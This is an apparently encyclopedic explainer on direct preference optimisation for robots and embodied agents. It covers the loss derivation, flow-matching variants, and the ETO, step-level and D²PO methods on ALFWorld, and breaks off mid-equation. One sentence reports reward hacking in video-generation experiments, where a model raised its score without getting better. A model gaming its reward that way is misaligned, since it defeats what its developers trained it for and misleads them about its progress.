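# Direct preference optimisation on self-generated data for robots and other embodied agents

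## How direct preference optimisation works when the data come from a robot's own attempts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of behaviours, one marked better than the other, to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, with people choosing between two written answers. Roboticists have since applied it to embodied agents, which act step by step in a physical or simulated world and whose actions change what they observe next. An embodied agent can supply the behaviours to compare by attempting a task many times. A person or a program then ranks the attempts, and the ranking becomes training data.

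An agent's policy is the model that maps its observations and an instruction to actions. In current robots this is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a pretrained vision-language model and takes camera images as its observations. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, surveyed 89 works and found that the default way to prepare a VLA for work is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the target robot, which trains the policy to imitate given actions. They say reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. Developers who use preference training do so after SFT. For example, the system in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) starts with 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers, continues with SFT on a few hundred demonstrations per task, and then applies preference optimisation to the resulting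 policy's failures.

### What imitation does with a failed attempt

A robot arm might, for example, have to pick up a mug and set it on a tray. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, it succeeds in, say, 60 of 100 attempts. In most of the 40 failures, the gripper closes a centimetre short of the handle, and in the rest it lets go of the mug too early. Each attempt by the current policy is called a rollout, and its sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

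SFT trains the policy only by raising the log-probability of each recorded action in the situation where it was recorded. It can't use failed rollouts, because imitating them would teach the arm to miss. The obvious way to learn from the 100 attempts is therefore filtered behaviour cloning, which is SFT on the demonstrations plus the 60 successes. This wastes the 40 failures, which show which of the policy's own motions end badly. A competent demonstrator hardly ever makes those motions, so the demonstrations contain few examples of them.

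Having a person step in recovers only part of the loss. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action in the states that the learner reaches. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, point out that a failure in DAgger triggers a correction but never enters the training objective as a separate signal. Collecting more attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that learn from their own practice, note that autonomous data often bring modest gains, which level off and can reverse.

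DPO makes use of a failed rollout by pairing it with a successful one. For example, a preference pair might consist of a rollout in which the gripper closed on the handle, marked as chosen, and one in which it closed short of the handle, marked as rejected.

### From a preference to a loss

Write $s$ for the situation (images, instruction, joint readings) and $a$ for the behaviour, which may be a single action or a longer stretch. Suppose that every behaviour has a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that nobody observes directly. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links these hidden numbers to the choices that a labeller makes:

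$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a_w$ is the chosen behaviour and $a_l$ the rejected one. If two behaviours have equal rewards, the labeller picks either with probability one half. If their rewards differ by 2, the labeller picks the better one about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it, and the derivation relies on this.

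Before DPO, the standard procedure had two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ that scores well on it without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the behaviours that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The scale $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could shift towards behaviours that were missing from the reward model's data and for which its scores are meaningless.

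This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own behaviour, so they combine into a single average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. That in turn equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(s,a)\Big)$$

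A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one behaviour's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e$, about 2.7. The term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but computing it means summing over every behaviour possible in $s$, which takes too much computation to be practical.

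Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, both behaviours share the situation $s$, and so the unaffordable $Z(s)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of two policies, with no reward model anywhere. Training the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising

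$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Each of the two scaled log-ratios is the implicit reward of a behaviour.

Consider one pair from the mug task, with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the policy and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Later in training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen behaviour and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about seven times as likely as the reference to produce the chosen behaviour, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47.

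The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen behaviour and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. In the example, the sigmoid factor is 0.38. It would be 0.62 if the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, so pairs that the policy still gets wrong receive more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with a separate reward model at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

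The loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the probabilities of the chosen and rejected attempts can fall together, which does real harm on hardware. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the labeller, meaning whatever decides which member of a pair is chosen, is sometimes inconsistent, as people are. An automatic success check always chooses success over failure, but no finite difference in reward produces a probability of exactly one. The loss on such pairs therefore keeps shrinking however large the margin becomes, and largely the learning rate and the number of training steps keep the policy near its reference.

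### The probability of an action

The probabilities in the loss are easy to obtain for a language model, but for a robot this depends on how its policy outputs actions.

Some VLAs write actions as tokens, just as a language model writes words. They usually output an action chunk, a short block of consecutive actions. The simplest scheme, described in *TOAST* (2026), divides the range of each action dimension into bins and uses one token per dimension per time step. An eight-step chunk for an arm with seven action dimensions therefore needs 56 tokens. A compressed scheme called FAST needs fewer because it transforms the motion into frequencies, then merges common patterns. In both schemes, the network assigns a score to each possible token, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The log-probability of the whole chunk is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional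 on the tokens before it. Computing the DPO loss takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference.

A whole trajectory works the same way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, an early use of preference training on a VLA, write its log-ratio as a sum over steps:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{trajectory})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{trajectory})} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

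where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and the instruction stays fixed. The physics of the scene drops out, because a mug slides in the same way whichever policy pushed it. Small changes add up quickly in such a sum. If each of 200 actions becomes 1% more probable, the log-ratio of the trajectory is already about +2, the value in the worked example. There is a catch in the theory, though. The closed-form solution is exact for trajectories only when a given action in a given state always has the same result. Where chance plays a part, the ideal distribution would also make lucky slides more common, and no policy can arrange that.

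Many of the strongest robots do not use tokens. Kadam and Parsa name flow matching as the current default in frontier systems. A flow-matching policy starts with a block of random noise in the shape of an action chunk. The network uses a learned velocity field to predict which direction each number in the block should move, and the numbers move a small step that way. After a fixed number of steps, the block is a usable motion. Diffusion policies also start from noise and remove it in stages.

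Neither process yields the probability of the result. The density at the final chunk depends on how the field stretched and squeezed the space around it on the way, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, observe that a direct calculation is inaccurate with the few steps that robots use. (Their own solution is to add a little noise at each step, so that every step has a known probability, and then to apply reinforcement learning.) Preference methods mostly replace the log-probability with something that the policy computes anyway, its training error. To train a flow-matching policy, one takes a recorded chunk $a$, mixes it with noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$, and has the network $v_\theta$ predict the direction from the noise to the chunk. The squared error of that prediction, averaged over many draws, stands in for the negative log-probability. In the form that Wu and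 colleagues use for robots:

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big\|\,v_\theta\big((1-t)\epsilon + t a,\; t,\; s\big) - (a-\epsilon)\Big\|^2, \qquad \hat r_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\Big)$$

The implicit reward of a chunk is thus positive when the policy predicts it better than the reference does. The DPO loss uses the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected chunks in place of the scaled log-ratios.

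The justification comes from diffusion models. As *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains, a standard lower bound on a diffusion model's log-probability can be written as a sum of weighted denoising errors, so an improvement in those errors approximates the log-ratio. Wallace and colleagues used this to build Diffusion-DPO in 2024, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended it to flow matching in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. A strict derivation gives the errors a weight that varies with the amount of noise. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' video experiments, this weight led to visual artefacts and to reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without getting better, so they replaced it with a constant. The formula above also uses a constant weight. It therefore departs from the quantity in the original derivation in two ways, first by using a bound and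 then by using a weight chosen because it worked better on video.

The scale of the margin changes as well. Suppose the error on the chosen chunk falls from 0.30 to 0.26 while the error on the rejected one rises from 0.30 to 0.33. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is only 0.0035, and reaching the worked example's margin of 0.5 would take a $\beta$ of about 14. A $\beta$ that suits a token policy is therefore a poor guide to the right value for a flow-matching one.

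### The loop and its variants

With a loss in hand, learning from the robot's own attempts takes five steps.

1. Collect: run the current policy on a set of tasks and record the rollouts.
2. Label: decide how good each one was, with a success check, a scoring program, a model or a person.
3. Pair: match better behaviours with worse ones.
4. Train: minimise the preference loss on the pairs against the frozen reference policy, often with some SFT on good behaviour mixed in.
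5. Redeploy: put the updated policy on the robot.

One pass through the five steps is a round. A single round stays close to what the derivation assumes. Rafailov and colleagues sample both candidate answers from the reference model. When the comparisons come from elsewhere, they advise first fitting a reference model to the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. A robot that learns from its own rollouts has no such mismatch at the start, because the policy that produced the data is the reference. But the pairs show the old policy's mistakes. Once the arm has stopped closing its gripper short of the handle, further training on those misses does little, and the new policy may make a different mistake, such as knocking the tray.

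Training in several rounds addresses this by collecting new data each time. Zhang and colleagues do so by analogy with reinforcement learning, where data from the current policy often lead to better results than older data. Designers must then choose whether to update the reference policy between rounds. Wu and colleagues use the policy from the previous round as the new reference. The penalty then discourages large changes within each round but does not limit the total distance from the original SFT model. Even with repeated rounds, training can only rank behaviour that appears in the data, so a motion that the policy never makes will be missing from the pairs unless someone demonstrates it.

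Pairing also involves choosing whether the two behaviours start from the same state, which the cancellation of $Z(s)$ requires. If the successful rollout began with the mug under the gripper and the failed one with the mug at the edge of the table, the two normalising terms differ and the loss leaves out that difference. Training then credits the policy's actions for a success that was partly due to an easier start.

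The easiest way to get two actions for the same state is to sample both without moving the robot. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) queries the model several times for one observation, scores the outputs with a second model, and keeps the best and the worst as a pair. It trains with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. The preferences then depend entirely on a scorer that has not seen what the actions would do. Other developers compare complete attempts. *STARE-VLA* (2025) trains on pairs of successful and failed trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues specify that both members of a pair begin in the same initial state. But after the first different action, the two attempts go through different states, and for most of these states the data contain only one action, with no alternative to compare it with.

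A failed attempt of 200 actions may contain 150 good ones before the gripper slips, but training on comparisons of whole trajectories makes all 200 less likely. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wu and colleagues hold that it dilutes the signal at each state. Zhang and colleagues favour whole trajectories because, they argue, judgements of single steps are noisy and only the full attempt reflects the goal. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on the task's length and how well the labeller can judge a single step.

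### What a body changes

A robot's action changes the scene in which it takes its next action, whereas a chatbot's bad answer to one prompt does not affect the next prompt. This already causes problems in imitation learning. If the gripper drifts slightly off the mug into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good action available, and small errors compound. In preference training, changing one early action also changes which states the policy reaches afterwards, including states that appear in none of the preference pairs.

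Collecting attempts on a robot is also slow. A language model needs only computing time to produce thousands of answers in parallel. At two minutes per rollout, including resetting the scene, 1,000 rollouts on one arm take more than 33 hours, and Luo and colleagues note that they also require supervision and cause wear. Some attempts do damage that restoring an earlier version of the software cannot repair. Because the method needs failures to use as rejected examples, the training data one can collect on hardware depends partly on which failures one can tolerate.

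A person, or a second policy trained for the purpose, must also reset the scene between attempts. Two answers from a language model to the same prompt start from exactly the same point without a reset, but the starting states of two physical rollouts match only as closely as the objects are put back. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts over time. A pair that is supposed to share a state may differ by a few millimetres, which can determine which attempt succeeds on a precise task.

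Labels are also harder to get. Software agents can often run a test that shows whether their code works, whereas a robot depends on sensors, people or learned detectors. An automatic check on a grasp can miss an error it does not sense, and Luo and colleagues warn that training may then reinforce the error and the robot may carry it out. Even a correct label can leave out useful detail. A "failed" label does not show whether the gripper was in the wrong place or the mug slipped out of a good grasp, and these problems call for different changes.

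Simulation removes much of the expense because a program can restore any state exactly and nothing breaks, and much of the research on preference training for robots is done in simulation. But simulation leaves out some physical effects, and Luo and colleagues see the advantage of real hardware in contact, sensing and wear.

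## ETO: a household text agent that learns from its failed attempts

Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) is an early use of DPO on an agent's own failed attempts. Song, Yin and colleagues developed it in *Trial and Error* (2024) for language models that act by writing commands. They tested it in three environments, including ALFWorld, a household simulated entirely in text.

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built the ALFWorld environment from ALFRED, a benchmark of visual household tasks. Each attempt begins with a description of the room and an instruction. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent is in a room with an armchair and a coffee table and has to put a pillow in the armchair. It chooses from about ten skills, such as going to an object, opening it, taking something from it, and heating,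 cooling or cleaning things.

This agent is embodied only in a limited sense. Its actions change what it observes next, so it has to open the fridge to learn what is inside, but it has no camera or arm. A command to take a potato from the sink either works completely or returns the message that nothing happens, so the agent never has to deal with inaccurate grasps or slipping objects. Attempts take few resources and are easy to repeat, as in any simulation, and the environment checks whether the agent has finished the task. ALFWorld therefore tests whether an agent can search a house and put steps in the right order, without most of the difficulties of a physical body.

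### Pairing each failure with an expert's success

Song and colleagues first use SFT to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open language model from 2023, to imitate expert trajectories for 3,321 ALFWorld tasks. People supplied the actions, and GPT-4 added a rationale before each one because the agent has to write a thought and then a command at every step. The loss covers the agent's thoughts and commands but not the environment's replies.

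The trained agent then attempts each of the same tasks once. In ALFWorld, an attempt gets a final reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues compare this reward with that of the expert trajectory for the same task. They form a preference pair with the higher-reward trajectory as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one, and discard the pair if the rewards are equal. They then train the agent on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, applied to whole trajectories. In the next round, the updated agent attempts the tasks again and serves as the new reference policy.

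Under this rule, an agent that succeeds in ALFWorld only ties with a successful expert, so its successes are left out of the preference data. Only its failures are used, as rejected examples paired with chosen expert trajectories. The other two environments give partial rewards between 0 and 1, so the agent can sometimes score higher than the expert and supply the chosen trajectory. This is possible in WebShop, a simulated online shop, because some of its expert trajectories come from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept any of these with a reward above 0.7.

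Using the expert this way guarantees a good alternative for every failure, even on tasks the agent never solves. The SFT stage also fits the reference policy to the chosen trajectories, as Rafailov and colleagues advise.

The pairing has two weaknesses, however. The trajectories in a pair differ in author as well as outcome, and the loss cannot separate the two. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by making GPT-4's style of rationale more probable, which does not help the agent complete its task. The pairs also don't show the agent how to recover from a mistake. If it walks away from the fridge empty-handed, training lowers the probability of what it did next, but the expert never reached that state, so the pair contains no better action for it.

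### Results against imitation and reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues compared ETO with four alternatives, all built on the same SFT agent: plain SFT, filtered behaviour cloning, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and best-of-10. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly on the final reward. Best-of-10 samples ten attempts at each test task and keeps the one with the highest reward. ScienceWorld, the third environment, simulates school science experiments in text. The "unseen" columns show scores on new variations of the training tasks, so an agent that practised boiling water may have to boil lead. The scores are average rewards multiplied by 100, which in ALFWorld equals the percentage of tasks completed.

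| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 62.9 | 66.4 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| PPO | 22.1 | 29.1 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |

ETO has the highest score in every column, and its largest gain over SFT is 12 points, on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. It also improved agents built on Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, which has 140 seen and 134 unseen tasks, ETO completed about 12 and 7 more tasks than SFT, respectively, and about 8 more than filtered behaviour cloning on each set. Because each method has only one reported score, it is hard to tell how much of an 8-task gap would remain after another training run. ETO's consistent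 gains across environments and models are better evidence for the method than any single ALFWorld figure.

The best-of-10 result helps explain why the expert's half of the pair is useful. The SFT agent completed only about three more of the seen ALFWorld tasks when it was scored on the best of ten tries than when it had a single try, so its failures were mostly systematic. If the same holds on the training tasks, collecting more of the agent's own successes would add little for the tasks it finds hard, while the expert trajectories show a solution to each one.

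PPO reduced the SFT agent's success on seen ALFWorld tasks from 60% to 22%. Song and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, made worse by a reward of 0 or 1 that arrives only at the end. Later reinforcement learning methods do much better in ALFWorld, so the result is evidence about PPO in that set-up, not about reinforcement learning in general.

### Where the gains stop

ETO is designed to improve the agent over repeated rounds, but the gains did not last. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds and later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third rounds the agent did worse than the SFT agent it had started from. The ALFWorld scores in the table come from a single round.

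Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The expert trajectories stay fixed and the agent explores the same training tasks each time, so the pairs offer little variety. As the agent improves, it also fails less often on those tasks, which leaves fewer pairs. They suggest that ALFWorld suffers most because its reward doesn't distinguish an attempt that almost succeeded from one that went wrong immediately. Another likely cause is that ETO's loss has no SFT term to stop the expert's behaviour from becoming less probable along with the failures.

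Song and colleagues also tried training without expert trajectories, but only on WebShop. The untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 17.9 on average there, but it completed no ALFWorld tasks, which would have left no successes to use as the chosen attempts. They had the model attempt each shopping task several times with random sampling and paired its better attempts with its worse ones, so both sides of every pair came from the agent.

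DPO on these pairs alone lowered the score to 12.5. Filtered behaviour cloning instead raised it to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2, well below the 63.1 from SFT on expert trajectories. Imitating the agent's better attempts produced nearly all of the improvement, and DPO added 2.8 points once the agent was reasonably competent. This is the only experiment in the paper in which the agent generated all of its own training data, and it covers one environment and one small model.

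### Scoring single steps

Because an agent may act sensibly for several steps before its first mistake, Song and colleagues also tried a version that compares single actions. They replayed the expert's actions up to some step, let the agent continue from there, and judged its next action by the final reward. With the same training settings as ETO, this version scored 8.3 on WebShop, compared with ETO's 67.4. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty raised the score only to 62.8, slightly below SFT. The final reward from a single continuation is a poor measure of an action, because the agent can take a good action and still make a mistake later.

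Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, replaced the single continuation with an average of several. A frozen copy of the SFT agent acts as the labeller. After an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it plays the task to the end $N$ times with random sampling, and the score of the action is the average final reward of these continuations:

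$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(e^{(i)}\big)$$

where $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th completed trajectory. They use five continuations. For the last action of a trajectory, they use the actual final reward.

To find mistakes, they replay the first $t-1$ expert actions and let the current agent continue from that state. They keep a pair if the expert's action scores higher than the agent's by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's. Suppose the task is to cool a potato and put it in the microwave, and the expert has just reached the sink, where a potato lies. The expert picks it up, and four of five continuations succeed, so the action scores 0.8. The agent tries to cool the potato without picking it up, and only one of five continuations succeeds, so its action scores 0.2. The difference of 0.6 exceeds the ALFWorld threshold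 of 0.5, so they keep the pair. If two of the agent's continuations had succeeded, the difference would have been 0.4, and they would have discarded it.

The agent trains on the sum of three losses:

- Outcome DPO compares a whole successful trajectory with a whole failed one, as in ETO.
- Step DPO compares the expert's trajectory from step $t$ onwards with the agent's from the same step. Both have an identical history, as DPO requires. Despite the name, it covers everything after the mistake as well as the mistaken action.
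- SFT raises the probability of the successful trajectory directly, which the two DPO losses do not guarantee.

With Llama-2-7B, this method scored 70.3 on seen ALFWorld tasks and 74.7 on unseen ones, compared with 68.6 and 72.4 for ETO. Xiong and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 2.5% and 3.2%, which correspond to about two and three more completed tasks. The gain on WebShop was larger, from 67.4 to 71.3. They report each method's best round, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

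They also removed one loss at a time. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the score fell from 74.7 to 72.4 without outcome DPO, to 70.2 without step DPO and to 64.9 without SFT. The last score is below the original SFT agent's 67.2, which suggests that the preference losses harm the agent when no other loss keeps the probability of good behaviour high. On InterCodeSQL, a database-query environment, removing SFT roughly halved the score, from 61.3 to 31.7. The step pairs appear to add 4.5 points on ALFWorld, but the version without them is close to ETO with an extra SFT term and still scored 2.2 points below ETO, so differences of that size may come from the training settings.

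Scores improved for more rounds than with ETO. Over five rounds, the scores on unseen ALFWorld tasks were 68.7, 70.2, 74.7, 73.5 and 71.4. The first score was lower than ETO's after one round. Xiong and colleagues again attribute the decline after the third round to overfitting to a limited set of tasks.

The step labels contain errors. On WebShop, where a rule-based score for each page provides an independent check, the averaged continuations ranked at most 82% of action pairs correctly. The labels also require many more rollouts than ETO, which needs one attempt per task. For an expert trajectory of ten steps, the method may need one continuation by the agent and ten by the labeller at every step, or about 110 in all. This is manageable in simulation, where training on WebShop took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for ETO. On a robot arm that needs two minutes per rollout, the continuations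 would take more than three and a half hours for each task, and someone would have to restore the scene to a half-finished state before each one.

### Later results on ALFWorld

Both methods date from 2024, and their ALFWorld scores are now low. *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model of similar size. With this model, ETO reaches 70.3% on seen tasks and 74.2% on unseen ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, reaches 77.6% and 77.3%. The paper's own method, also based on reinforcement learning, reaches 98.6% and 97.8%.

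That last result comes from an easier version of the problem. The agent can act in up to four identical copies of the house at once, and the attempt counts as a success if it reaches the goal in any of them. For example, it can look for a candle on three shelves at the same time, each in a different copy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that parallel environments are hard to build in the real world.

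Most of the success also came before any reinforcement learning. SFT on about 500 trajectories written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger language model, brought the agent to 93.6% on seen tasks and 97.8% on unseen ones. The remaining training added five points on the seen tasks and nothing on the unseen ones. A comparison without the parallel houses suggests that the quality of the trajectories matters more than the loss function. SFT on trajectories found by tree search reached 91.4% on seen tasks and 92.5% on unseen ones, while DPO on pairs from such searches reached 91.4% and 93.3%.

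### Building pairs without running the environment

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, also use expert trajectories, but they don't have the model attempt the tasks. At each state in an expert trajectory, they sample four possible next actions from the current model and remove any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's action. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action is the chosen one. The environment never executes the model's actions, so each pair requires generating only a few lines of text. After some training, they sample new rejected actions from the updated model.

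To address the problem of style, they write both actions in the same format and vary that format during training, for example by renaming the tools. They also keep an SFT term in the loss. Without an initial SFT stage, accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, was zero.

Chen and Yuille did not test the method on ALFWorld. On τ-bench retail, a simulated customer-service task, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% after SFT, 20.9% with ETO and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. ETO's result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. GRPO scored 40.0%, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. On StableToolBench, much of the improvement came from the varied formats, which raised a 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 83.4% with SFT alone. The preference pairs then raised it to 90.9%.

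The saving depends on treating any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. A household agent that looks for a potato in the fridge before the sink may lose a step and still finish the task, but this method would mark its first move as rejected. Xiong and colleagues' continuations can show that such a detour is harmless, but they require running the environment many times. Chen and Yuille also note that their pairs cover only states in the expert trajectories, so the model gets no training on situations its own earlier mistakes create. They recommend the method for tasks where the expert data already include the important decisions.

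## D²PO: a household planner that finds its preference pairs by tree search

ETO uses expert trajectories as the preferred examples in most of its pairs. Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, replaced the expert with a search through a simulated house. Their method, Dual Preference Optimization (D²PO), trains a vision-language model to plan household tasks from images. At each step, the planner receives the goal, its earlier actions and a first-person view of the room. It then writes a line or two of reasoning and one action, such as "open microwave". The AI2-THOR simulator carries out the action with its own controller, so the planner chooses actions but does not control physical movement.

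### How the search works

The search starts from the first state of a training task and builds a tree. Each node is a state of the house, and each branch is an action. At every state, the search goes through four steps:

1. Propose: Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, samples five candidate actions.
2. Execute: the simulator tries each candidate from that state and returns a new image and a message that the action worked or failed.
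3. Score: OpenAI's GPT-4o, which acts as the judge, sees the goal, the earlier steps, the result and the new image, and rates the action's progress from 1 to 5. The search averages this rating with a feasibility score, which is 5 if the action worked and 0 if it failed.
4. Expand: every action with an average of at least 3.75 leads to a state that the search explores next.

A failed action can't average more than 2.5, so the search always drops it. An action that worked needs a rating of at least 3 ("moderate progress" in the judge's instructions) to be kept. One that worked but needlessly repeated the previous action is rated 2 and averages 3.5, just below the threshold.

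The search is breadth-first, exploring all the surviving states at one depth before going deeper, up to 25 actions. When a state meets the task's goal condition, the search follows the branches back to the start to recover the successful path.

### From a successful path to preference pairs

Suppose the goal is to hold a book beside a lit desk lamp, and the model proposes three actions per state instead of five. The table shows the states on the successful path, with each action's average score.

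| State | Action on the path | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| At the door, empty-handed | Find book (4.5) | Find lamp (4.0); pick up book (fails, 1.0) |
| Beside the book | Pick up book (5.0) | Find book again (3.5); turn on lamp (fails, 0.5) |
| Holding the book | Find lamp (4.5) | Put down book (3.0); turn on lamp (fails, 1.5) |
| Holding the book by the lamp | Turn on lamp (5.0) | Find lamp again (3.5); put down book (3.0) |

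At each state, the action on the path is the chosen one, and the search pairs it with every other candidate. The example therefore produces eight action pairs:

- at the door, "find book" over "find lamp" and over "pick up book";
- beside the book, "pick up book" over "find book" and over "turn on lamp";
- holding the book, "find lamp" over "put down book" and over "turn on lamp";
- by the lamp, "turn on lamp" over "find lamp" and over "put down book".

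Both actions in a pair follow the same history, as the DPO derivation requires. The same model also generated both, so training can't reduce the loss by making the model imitate an expert's style, as it can in ETO.

The labels are less reliable when the rejected action would also have worked. In the example, the agent could have gone to the lamp first, switched it on, fetched the book and returned, which takes five actions instead of four. The search kept that branch open, but "find lamp" still becomes a rejected action at the door. That label is reasonable if the aim is a short plan, but it would be wrong if the alternative were equally short.

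The search can find solutions that the model almost never produces in a single attempt. Suppose a task needs 12 useful actions in a row and the model proposes a useful one 40% of the time. A single attempt succeeds about once in 60,000 tries. If the model instead makes five independent proposals at each state, at least one is useful 92% of the time. The chance of a complete path then rises to about 38%, provided the judge always keeps the useful action. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B completed none of the cleaning, heating or cooling tasks in either test set. Wang and colleagues still collected enough successful paths to give these task types about the same share of the SFT data as the easier ones.

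### Learning what an action does

The second set of preferences concerns the next state. The model receives an image of the current state and the action on the successful path, and must describe the resulting scene. The chosen description matches the state that this action produced, and the rejected one matches a state that another candidate action produced. For "pick up book", the chosen description might be that the agent is holding the book, and the rejected one that the book is still on the bed.

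GPT-4o writes these descriptions from the images and the simulator's internal records. Because GPT-4o's style differs from the planner's, the planner first reproduces a description of the current state and then predicts the next one.

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods teach a planner what to do without teaching it the consequences. A planner trained that way may try to put down a plate it never picked up. They expect that learning to predict what it will observe after an action will give the planner an internal world model and improve its choice of actions, even though it doesn't have to predict states when it runs. Any benefit must therefore come through the network's weights, which both objectives train.

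Let $g$ be the goal, $h$ the history of images and actions, and $c$ the reasoning that the planner writes before action $a$. The action loss is the ordinary DPO loss on the reasoning and action together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w,a_w\mid g,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_w,a_w\mid g,h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l,a_l\mid g,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_l,a_l\mid g,h)}\right)$$

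The state loss has the same form. It compares two descriptions of the next state, $s'_w$ and $s'_l$, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$:

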